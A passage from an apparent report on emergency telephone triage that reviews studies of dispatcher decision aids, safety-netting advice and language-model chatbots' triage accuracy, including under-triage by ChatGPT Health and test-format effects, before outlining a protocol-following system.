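The model and the dispatchers tended to recognise the same arrests, which explains much of the result. Of the 1,110 arrests in calls the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the model 85.0%. When the model raised an alert and the system hid it, dispatchers still recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so an alert could have helped only with the remaining 9.5%. The researchers had planned the trial's size around a difference of ten percentage points, which was out of reach even if dispatchers had followed every alert.

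Dispatchers also failed to recognise 22 arrests despite a correct alert on the screen. They had reason to be sceptical, since only 17.8% of alerts were correct. The tool also gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A dispatcher could not see whether an alert came from a description of gasping breaths or from a chance combination of words, so she had no quick way to tell correct alerts from false ones.

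The timing suggests that dispatchers mostly waited for their own evidence. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. Blomberg and colleagues regret not training the dispatchers more thoroughly. Training might have helped, but the same dispatchers handled both kinds of call, so they may also have learned from the visible alerts and done better in the control group.

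If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across the two groups and sent a full emergency response to another 1,519 patients who were not in cardiac arrest. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, and it would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. A service could instead send the ambulance automatically and let the dispatcher cancel it after two or three more questions. Ignoring an alert would then no longer delay help, but the trial did not test this design.

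### Which overrides to allow, and what to record

The Dutch results support letting people raise a call's urgency freely, as Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content also advises. Sensitivity rose by 13 or 14 percentage points for the two complaints where most overrides raised the urgency, and did not rise for the one where most lowered it. This comparison is indirect because each group included overrides in both directions, and the totals don't show the results for each direction separately.

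Downward overrides are harder to judge. A dispatcher makes one by ignoring an alert, and in 22 calls with a visible alert the patient was in cardiac arrest. But if dispatchers could not ignore alerts, they would have to follow a model whose alerts are wrong more than four times out of five. How much freedom people should have to downgrade depends on how reliable the recommendation is, which a service can only learn by following up the patients.

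In the stroke study, the Dutch nurses consulted the supervising doctor in 59% of calls. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the doctors, or to discussion between two people who each had part of the relevant information. A service that let nurses overrule the protocol without a doctor to consult could not count on the same results.

Copenhagen kept better records than the Netherlands. Its system stored the exact time of every alert, including those the dispatcher ignored or never saw, so the researchers could calculate what following the alerts would have achieved. An AI assistant that can depart from a written escalation rule could log the same details automatically.

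In the Netherlands, nurses are supposed to enter a reason when they overrule the NTS, but they can finish the call without one. In about a fifth of the stroke calls, the final urgency was unclear even from both the recording and the written record. A nurse might tell the caller that an ambulance was on its way while the system still showed U3. Three general practitioners, who did not know the diagnoses, had to decide what urgency she had given. An auditor with only the written record would have concluded that she followed the software and sent help too slowly. The missing reasons also make the protocol harder to fix, because its developers can count how often nurses disagreed with it but can't see which symptom they thought it had missed.

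## Safety-netting: what callers are told before the call ends

A nurse who advises home care judges that the illness is harmless and will stay that way, whether she followed the protocol or overruled it. She can be wrong because she missed a sign or because the sign had not appeared yet. A child in the first hours of meningitis can seem to have an ordinary cold, and a nurse who asks about a rash at eight in the evening cannot learn of one that appears at midnight. Safety-netting can shorten the time a patient spends at home after a wrong decision, though it doesn't make the decision more accurate.

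Suppose triage nurses advise home care for 1,000 callers, and 5 of them turn out to be seriously ill. For safety-netting to help one of the five, the nurse has to name the right warning sign, and the caller has to remember it, notice it and act on it in time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so about two of the five callers seek care in time. At 90% per step, about three do.

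### Neighbour's questions and the parts of good advice

Roger Neighbour, a British general practitioner, introduced the term "safety-netting" in his 1987 book *The Inner Consultation*. He wanted doctors to ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. A caller needs to know the answers too, because the nurse won't be there to see the illness change.

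Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, drew 15 recommendations from 95 documents on the subject. The core of them fits into a short speech. Here a nurse is talking to the father of a four-year-old who has vomited three times since lunch but has no red flags:

| Part of the advice | What the nurse might say |
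|---|---|
| The uncertainty | "This is most likely a stomach bug, but it's too early to be sure." |
| The specific signs | "Watch for a stiff neck, blood in the vomit, or Sam becoming hard to wake." |
| The action | "If he's hard to wake, call an ambulance. For the other two, take him straight to the emergency department." |
| The time limit | "If he's still vomiting at this time tomorrow, ring us again, even if nothing else has changed." |
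| The check | "Can you tell me what you'll be looking out for tonight?" |

The words "even if nothing else has changed" matter because patients fear looking like time-wasters if they come back with the same symptom. Friedemann Smith and colleagues therefore recommend explicitly inviting patients to return. They also found that parents respond better to uncertainty when the clinician names the most likely illness than when she only says she doesn't know.

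In practice, safety-netting advice is often vague. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, analysed recordings of 318 British consultations. The doctors gave safety-netting advice in 65% of them. Just over half of the advice was generic, such as coming back if there were "any problems", and 78% gave no timescale. Doctors were more specific when planning treatment than at the end of the visit, when nearly three-quarters of the advice was generic. One doctor gave safety-netting advice for 18% of the problems patients raised and another for 89%.

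Patients who go home without a prescription may get the least advice. In *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care*, doctors gave full advice to 10 of the 14 patients who got an immediate or delayed antibiotic prescription, but to only 16 of the 63 who got none. Clinicians also tend not to mention that the diagnosis might be wrong. Most participants in *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* left this out when they told patients to return if they got worse.

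### Actors with nosebleeds and fevers

Unlike those studies, *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008) tested telephone triage, at 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres some years before the Netherlands adopted its triage standard. Simulated patients rang each centre 21 times, presenting seven cases three times each, for a total of 357 calls. None of the centres noticed that the patients were simulated.

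No case was an immediate emergency. Four patients could safely stay at home, and three needed to see a doctor that evening. Six cases formed pairs that differed in a single answer, which the caller gave only if asked. In one pair, a parent rang about a vomiting five-year-old. In the more dangerous version, the parent remembered, when asked about head injuries, that the boy had fallen that afternoon and had a swelling on the back of his head.

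On average, call-takers asked 21% of the questions that a panel of general practitioners considered obligatory. They chose the right urgency in 58% of calls, too low an urgency in 41% and too high an urgency in 1%. The 58% overstates how well they judged urgency, because four of the seven cases needed only self-care, and telling every caller to stay at home would have been right in 57% of calls. Of the 153 calls that should have led to a visit that evening, only 17 did, and the researchers could find no clinical reason for 7 of those. One call-taker heard about a nosebleed and several bruises, suspected a problem with the blood, and told the caller to see a doctor the following week.

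Good safety-netting could have limited the harm from such mistakes, but call-takers gave, on average, only 40% of the advice that the panel wanted. Some gave almost 90% of it, and others at the same centres gave none. Adults with a fever got the least, at 26%, and call-takers also asked them the fewest obligatory questions. In one version of that case, the patient had been taking malaria tablets irregularly and needed an examination the same evening. The score combines home care tips with warning signs, so it doesn't measure how many callers were told what to watch for. Still, Dutch centres ended about 1.25 million calls with self-care advice in 2005, and this study suggests that many of those callers had little guidance on what to do if they got worse.

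### What callers remember and do

Hansen and Hunskaar (2011), in *Understanding of and adherence to advice after telephone counselling by nurse*, interviewed 100 people who had rung a Norwegian emergency clinic and received only a nurse's advice. The interviews took place an average of nine days after the call, and a research assistant listened to the recordings for comparison. All but one caller said they had understood. Their accounts matched the recordings 82.6% of the time overall, but only 73% on whether the nurse had clearly explained what to look for. Seventy-nine callers remembered an offer to ring back if necessary, while the assistant heard a clear offer in 63 recordings.

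Ninety-three callers said they followed the advice, including all 74 who said they trusted the nurse. Ten patients got worse. Five contacted their own doctor and four contacted the clinic again, so at least one did neither. Callers who were told what to look for were not detectably more or less likely to seek help again, but 100 callers are far too few to settle that. Hansen and Hunskaar suggest asking callers to repeat the advice, especially callers with limited Norwegian, who trusted the nurse less and more often felt that she hadn't answered their questions.

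Larger studies show that callers follow some dispositions much more often than others. Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher (2012), in *Patient compliance with telephone triage recommendations*, combined 13 studies and found that 62% of patients complied overall, but compliance was low when the advice was to see a general practitioner. Some who didn't comply said they had heard a different disposition. Nurses might have discovered this by asking them to repeat the advice.

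The table below compares three sets of figures. The first is from a review by Blank and colleagues, as summarised in *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*. The second is from *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* (Tran, Gibson and colleagues, 2017), which linked calls to an Australian helpline with other health records. The third is from *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022), which did the same for about 759,000 NHS 111 calls in London.

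| Advice | Earlier studies (median) | Australia, age 45 and over | London, NHS 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to emergency or urgent care | 75% | 69% | 43% |
| See a doctor | 66% | 65% | 35% |
| Look after yourself at home | 77% | 78% | 81% |

London's 35% is probably much too low. The records covered out-of-hours doctors but not ordinary surgeries, so a caller who saw her own doctor on Monday morning counted as having ignored the advice. The 81% is also flawed, because Nakubulwa and colleagues counted callers as following self-care advice only if they used no other service for the same complaint. A mother who kept her son at home, saw the warning sign the handler had described and took him to hospital would count as non-compliant, although she had done what she was told. About 5% of callers told to look after themselves went next to an emergency department, and the records don't show which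 of them distrusted the advice and which followed all of it.

### Whether safety-netting changes outcomes

Very little evidence shows that safety-netting works. Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed 95 documents, of which only two were randomised trials, and found too little research on remote consultations to make specific recommendations about them. In *Can safety-netting improve cancer detection in patients with vague symptoms?*, Nicholson, Mant and Bankhead (2016) call safety-netting best practice but acknowledge that nobody has shown whether it improves cancer detection.

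The best trials involve children whom clinicians saw in person. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 studies. Written advice reduced the odds of a return visit by 26% compared with usual care, and may also have reduced antibiotic prescribing. Videos, websites and spoken advice seemed to improve parents' knowledge, but written advice had no clear effect on it.

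Fewer return visits would be good if the children who stayed at home were well. But safety-netting is also supposed to bring back children who need care, and the total number of visits doesn't show whether those children returned. The pooled results don't include the most important outcome here, which is how quickly seriously ill children reached hospital.

A trial to test whether safety-netting prevents harm would have to be very large. In the American studies of children's call centres, about two calls in every 1,000 involved a possible under-referral followed by a hospital stay. To have a good chance of detecting a reduction from two per 1,000 to one, researchers would need roughly 23,000 callers in each group. They would also have to give one group worse advice, or at least the usual vague advice. Clear safety-netting takes little time and probably helps, so nurses have good reason to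 give it anyway. But a service shouldn't accept more doubtful home-care decisions on the assumption that safety-netting will catch the mistakes.

### Two uses of "if"

An AI assistant can produce all five parts of the nurse's speech in seconds, but it is particularly at risk of using conditional advice to avoid making a decision.

Suppose a father writes that his six-year-old daughter fell off a swing an hour ago and has a bump on her forehead. The assistant asks whether she passed out, has vomited, or seems drowsy or confused. He answers no and adds that she is drawing. The assistant tells him that she can stay at home, but that he should call an ambulance if she becomes hard to wake. This is an *added condition*, in which the assistant makes a decision from the facts available and says what would change it.

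Suppose another father sends the same first message, and the assistant replies at once that most bumps are harmless but that he should take his daughter to hospital if she passed out or has vomited. This is a *substituted condition*. The assistant could have asked whether either had already happened, but it gave him a rule and left him to do the triage.

When he reads the condition in a list, he may wrongly decide on his own that it doesn't apply. Perhaps she was sick in the car and he blamed the ice cream. If the assistant had asked whether she had vomited, he would probably have said yes and mentioned the ice cream, and the assistant could have judged how much that mattered. The parent in the Dutch script remembered the boy's fall only when asked a question. A written list might have prompted the same memory, but nobody would then have checked how the parent interpreted it.

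So an assistant should ask about anything the user can answer now and give conditional advice only about what may happen later. Some signs need both, since a child who hasn't vomited yet may do so in an hour. Because users don't always reply, and someone in real danger shouldn't have to answer questions first, the assistant can start with the most urgent condition: "If she's hard to wake now, call an ambulance. If not, has she vomited?" This follows the order of a nurse's protocol, and the assistant still has to decide about every child who is awake.

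Substituted conditions also make an assistant harder to audit. The reply to the second father suits both a child who needs hospital and a child who doesn't, so it can never be clearly wrong. Researchers who test chatbots have to decide how to score such answers. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports that a model repeatedly failed to turn red flags into a suitably urgent main recommendation. It warns that evaluators could easily miss this failure if they looked only for general language about urgency.

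Good wording also doesn't ensure that callers understand the advice or act on it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* rated chatbots' answers to questions about breathing and lung problems. Grok 4.1's answers were the shortest and easiest to read, but they less often included safety-netting or complete warning signs. The study didn't test whether patients understood the answers or acted on them.

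### Follow-up that doesn't depend on the user

*Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* distinguishes safety-netting advice, which applies only if something happens, from follow-up, which happens regardless. In the British recordings, doctors planned some follow-up for 71% of the problems for which Edwards and colleagues found no safety-netting advice. An assistant that writes only in reply to the user can't follow up, so the user has to notice the change, recognise that it matters and start the conversation again.

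A scheduled message would reduce that burden. Two hours after the fall, the assistant could ask the first father whether his daughter is awake and behaving normally, and repeat the original questions. It would need access to the earlier conversation to know what had changed and to recognise a second report of the same problem, which nurses treat as a warning in itself. The father would also have the advice in writing, unlike most callers to a nurse.

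A check-in message is hardest to follow up when a father doesn't answer, because he may be asleep or in an ambulance with his daughter. The developer would have to decide in advance whether to respond with another message, a phone call from a nurse or nothing. A phone call requires his number, his consent and a nurse on duty. Friedemann Smith and colleagues report that clinicians often prefer to leave follow-up to the patient, while some patients want the clinician to take charge of it. Their expert panel advised settling openly who is responsible. An assistant should do the same, because a user who expects a message may wait for it instead of acting. William Mead's mother was waiting for a call that 111 had promised within six hours. An assistant that promises to check in should therefore also tell the user which signs mean he shouldn't wait.

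## ChatGPT Health: triage by learned judgment, and the dispute over how to test it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. One of its stated purposes was to help decide how urgently a user should follow up with a clinician. A triage nurse makes that decision using a protocol that reviewers can read. Outside researchers had no such document for ChatGPT Health, so they had to judge it by its answers.

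A team at Mount Sinai in New York began the first independent test two days after the launch and reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. A team in Australia replied that much of that figure depended on the format of the test.

### 960 responses to 60 vignettes

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They submitted each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, always in a new conversation. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. According to their log, the underlying model was GPT-5 mini in its "thinking" mode.

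Every prompt offered four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The model was told to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had used published guidelines to decide the correct answers. They accepted a single letter for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct letter.

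| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. For the harmless complaints, adding measurements cut over-triage from 95% to 34%. Some of the over-triage was also mild. The physicians thought a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding could stay at home, while ChatGPT Health recommended more care in 31 of 32 responses, as a cautious doctor might well do.

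### The four vignettes behind the 52%

Only four vignettes had D as the single correct answer. They describe two patients, each with and without measurements. One has an asthma attack, and the other has *diabetic ketoacidosis*, in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood.

| Emergency | Responses under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
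| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| All four vignettes | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta (added later) | 0 of 128 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. A reviewer for the journal worried that four vignettes were too few to support the study's main claim, and noted that 960 responses amount to less testing than the number suggests if the 16 variations hardly change the answer. On 27 January the team tried the four textbook emergencies in the last row, and ChatGPT Health sent every patient to the emergency department. Including those responses lowers under-triage from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the team chose.

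The scoring could also hide failures. For 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, the physicians accepted either C or D, so advice to see a doctor within two days counted as correct.

The asthma result is still worrying. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, oxygen was low and carbon dioxide slightly high, which together with poor airflow can mean the lungs are about to fail. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health identified the carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It also recognised the ketoacidosis in responses that advised waiting a day or two, so in both cases it misjudged the urgency despite having the important facts.

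### Friends who play down the symptoms

ChatGPT Health changed its answer more often when a friend or relative minimised the symptoms. In the vignettes with two acceptable letters, 13.3% of responses differed from the baseline answer when such a remark was included, compared with 3.3% when it was not. The odds ratio was 11.7 (plausible range 3.7 to 36.6) in the team's statistical model, which allows for answers being easier to sway in some cases than in others.

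That large ratio is weak evidence of harm, because only 21 of the 40 changed answers were less urgent than the baseline, and 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the range the physicians accepted. In the vignettes with a single correct letter, the remark had no clear effect.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, was easier to mislead about a real emergency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on all 16 versions of the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in all 8 versions without a reassuring remark, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 chose it in all 16. These are single runs of one case, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 8 to 1. On real calls, a parent or spouse often makes such remarks, and a nurse can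 still ask the next question on her list.

The Mount Sinai team found no clear effect of race or sex, but under-triage was too rare in this analysis to rule one out. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from half to more than seven times those for white patients.

### Crisis banners that came and went

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 when the prompt also contained normal blood test results, which don't make a suicidal patient safer.

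The team then ran seven such scenarios, with and without measurements, and the banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release, quotes a senior author who calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", because they appeared more often for patients who had not described a method. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 when the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method in mind. All 23 came from one scenario and all 16 from one vignette, so "erratic" is a better description than "inverted". In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

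They counted only the banner, so some responses without one may still have mentioned a crisis line in the text.

### OpenAI's response

A spokesperson for OpenAI told Medical Economics that the company welcomed such research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI built the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions and add context. The spokesperson also said only a limited number of users had access and the company was still improving safety before a wider release. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

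The disclaimer is not an adequate reply to the study, because a product that advises people how soon to see a clinician is doing triage, whatever its maker calls it. The point about conversation is stronger, because the prompts included an instruction not to ask questions. It would be stronger still if OpenAI had supplied results from conversations in which ChatGPT Health could ask them.

The product has also changed since the January results, so they may not describe how it triages now. In July, OpenAI announced "Health in ChatGPT", a dedicated space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records*, 2026).

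### The same cases in four formats

During peer review, a reviewer suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and converting its answers to letters afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues still required it to answer with a letter because this makes results easy to reproduce, and they listed the requirement as a limitation. They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, since the information real users give is messier and less complete than a vignette.

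Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format mattered. They gave the baseline version of all 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. They used both the original prompt and a version in a patient's own words, and a physician checked that the facts and urgency stayed the same. Two of the models converted free-text answers to letters.

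| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy changed by only a few points, but under-triage of the four emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. The patient with ketoacidosis and no test results shows why. In free text, the models typically replied that this looked like ketoacidosis and advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. Because the scale has no letter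 for "today", they gave many of these answers a C, the same score as advice to see a doctor within two days. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they answered D all 12 times.

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on these four vignettes was a C, so none of them told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks.

An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. On an asthma case the team had written, GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models recommended emergency care in all 75 free-text answers but in only 10 of 75 when they had to pick a letter. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The team at first concluded that natural conversation rescues chatbot triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment. Requiring a model to pick a letter can evidently cause an error in one case and prevent one in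 another.

### What the reply does and doesn't explain

The 17% for the six models and the 52% for ChatGPT Health are not directly comparable, because the 17% comes from the baseline version of each vignette and the 52% from all 16 versions. On the baseline versions alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four. That figure understates how often it under-triaged, because for the asthma patient without measurements, the baseline response was the only one of 16 that recommended the emergency department.

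The asthma case with measurements allows a fairer comparison. With the original prompt, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose C for the same baseline text and 12 of its 15 variations. The format was identical, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The model behind ChatGPT Health in January, GPT-5 mini, may have been weaker. The reply therefore gives good reason not to generalise the 52% to all chatbots, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health itself.

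Part of the dispute is medical. The physician who audited the free-text answers, and who also co-wrote the reply, did not accept that D was the only defensible answer for someone who can speak in full sentences after four doses of an inhaler. The Mount Sinai physicians had agreed closely with one another, but they worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled. When doctors disagree about the correct answer, a test that accepts only one will mark the model wrong for some answers that a doctor would defend.

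Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the reply also cannot separate a change in advice from a change in scoring. Each format produced a fresh response, so a model may have given different advice when it had to choose a letter. For safety, the free-text answers matter more than the letters, because users read text. A model that would pick D when made to choose a letter, but in free text tells the user to check a few things first, has not yet told that user to go to hospital.

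The team also tried putting a triage instruction before the patient's message, telling the model to reason like an experienced clinician, to separate how serious an illness is from how soon someone must see it, and to choose one of four dispositions. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose to 90.0%, from 86.7% with the plain request for a letter, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. Each result comes from a single run, but a developer who writes such an instruction still has to test it on every model that will use it.

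### Answers that wait for information

Of the 720 free-text answers to the rewritten vignettes, 60% made escalation depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading. Only 37% asked the patient a direct question, and 9% asked for a measurement before deciding. On the four emergencies, 34 of 48 answers made escalation conditional. The researchers counted these by searching for key phrases, so the figures are approximate.

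Some of the conditions were about the future, such as tightness that returns within four hours. Others were about facts the patient could have reported at once. Answers that depend on such facts leave the triage to the patient, as with the father whose daughter had fallen off a swing. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see the conditional answers more favourably, as the first turn of a conversation that the test cuts short. That may be right for a user who checks the glucose and writes back, but a user who closes the app gets no further advice.

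### When people have to supply the facts

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, which according to Reuters (2026) ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. Participants read a scenario as if it were their own and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. Some used a chatbot, and the control group used whatever else they liked, such as a search engine. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) names the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all much older than those in the Australian reply.

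When the models received the full scenario, they identified the right disposition 56% of the time. People who used the same models identified it 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

Researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information (Nature Asia, 2026). Bean and colleagues say that users often didn't know what information the model needed, that small changes in a question produced very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply.

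A nurse following a protocol has to ask the questions on her list, so the caller doesn't need to know which facts matter. A chatbot that answers the first message relies on a worried person without medical training to decide which facts to mention.

A requirement to ask questions helps only if someone enforces it, though. The Dutch call-takers who spoke to simulated patients skipped most of the obligatory questions. Better questions would have solved only part of the problem in the British study, since the models were wrong 44% of the time even when given all the facts. The participants were also healthy people working from written scenarios. Someone who is actually ill can look at a rash or press on a sore spot, but may also be frightened or confused.

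### Anchoring on the chief complaint

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji attributes some of the failures in the British trial to models that focused narrowly on a single term. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) found a similar problem in newer models. The study tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemma 4 models and two Qwen 3.5 models on conversations between a nurse and a patient in an emergency department. A language model wrote 425 of the conversations from real hospital records, and clinicians wrote another 50.

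The models rated each case on a five-level urgency scale at five points in the conversation. They gave the first rating after four turns, when the patient had stated the *chief complaint*, the main reason for coming. The researchers measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Large errors lowered the score more than small ones.

The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record. They scored lower on the conversations, and giving them more of a conversation did not significantly improve their scores. They relied on the chief complaint and made little use of the rest. Deleting later parts of the conversation barely changed the ratings, but deleting the chief complaint shifted scores at every later point. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, scores returned to normal once it appeared.

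The models had registered the later information. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could both list red flags from the later turns, and found more in the most urgent cases. But in the four open models, whose probabilities the researchers could read directly, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on. ChatGPT Health had likewise noted the asthma patient's carbon dioxide level and still advised waiting.

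In another test, the models could choose when to commit to a rating. Most committed in the first half of the conversation, while three clinicians usually waited until later. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored around 0.9. The best model, the larger Gemma, scored 0.295, GPT-5.5 scored 0.280, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. Asking the models to reason at length first did not remove the problem.

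All the prompts gave the models the written rules of the urgency scale, so a lack of rules does not explain their failures. But the conversations were mostly artificial, and the models could not choose what to ask. The results may also differ for people at home, who have no nurse to take their pulse.

Anchoring would matter most when the important symptom is mentioned late. A student might write that he has a bad headache after a night out, and mention four messages later that his neck is stiff. A model that has already attributed the headache to a hangover may not change its advice, even if it can identify a stiff neck as a red flag. Under the first-positive rule, a "yes" to the stiff neck would count regardless of what the nurse had thought before, though she can still anchor earlier, when she picks the protocol.

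Rules in a prompt don't reliably have the same effect. In November 2026, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, compared a prompted language model with a version that had extra rules, using 10,030 emergency department cases. The version with rules chose the exact urgency level less often (43% compared with 57%) and under-triaged more than twice as often (30% compared with 13%). Among the most urgent patients, the plain version under-triaged 67% and the version with rules 85%. The version with rules gave the same level in all 20 runs of each of 40 vignettes. Bad rules could produce these results as easily as a bad way of applying them, so the comparison doesn't count against rules in general.

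### A test in which the model can ask

| Study | Models | Source of the facts | Could the model ask questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health (GPT-5 mini) | Complete vignette in one message | No |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Complete vignette in one message | In free text, but nobody answered |
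| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | A volunteer who had read a scenario | Yes |
| Srirag and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | A conversation written in advance | No |

Only the oldest models in the table could ask questions and get answers, so none of these studies tests OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT Health does better in conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since.

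Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with several turns in which the patient's answers come from a fixed script. The Dutch researchers used much the same method with people when they sent simulated patients to out-of-hours centres. For the diabetic patient, the opening message might mention only thirst and nausea. The script would include the diabetes, the glucose reading and the ketones, but reveal each only in reply to a question about it. A second script could be identical except for normal readings. A model that sent both patients to hospital would be cautious but would not have distinguished between them, and one that sent neither would have missed the emergency. Unlike a single-letter answer, the transcript would also show whether an error came from failing to ask a question or failing to use a fact the patient had given, two faults that need different repairs.

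Testers can't rely on a model's stated confidence to identify its triage errors. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so an escalation policy that called in a human only when the model reported low confidence would have missed every one.

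A scripted test should also score the model's first reply separately, as if the patient never wrote back. If the model only asks the diabetic patient about ketones, it may still reach the right disposition later, but a patient too drowsy to answer needs that first reply to say "go to the emergency department."

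## Language models that follow triage protocols question by question

A developer can have a language model answer the questions in a nurse's protocol and have ordinary software work out the disposition from the answers. Janiszewski and colleagues took this approach in ALLMTS, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 314 Schmitt-Thompson after-hours protocols for adults.

### From a nurse's note to a disposition

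ALLMTS starts from an intake note, the short record a nurse writes during a call, and doesn't talk to patients itself. One test note describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak half an hour before the call. She dropped a pan and couldn't move her fingers, but her strength returned within five minutes. She has high cholesterol but no headache or trouble with speech or vision.

1. The model extracts her age, her sex and her main reason for calling, which is arm weakness. If a note mentions something clearly more urgent than the stated complaint, the model treats that as the main reason.
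2. Software discards protocols that don't fit the patient. A search program then compares the note with the titles of the rest and keeps the 50 closest in meaning.
3. The model reads a short description of each of the 50 and picks one. It can't invent a protocol, because the software accepts only titles on the list or "none".
4. The model answers every triage question in that protocol as true or false, from the ambulance questions down to home care.
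5. Software applies the first-positive rule. The most urgent question with a "true" answer fixes the disposition. If that question is a link to a more suitable protocol, the system switches to it and repeats step 4, up to five times.

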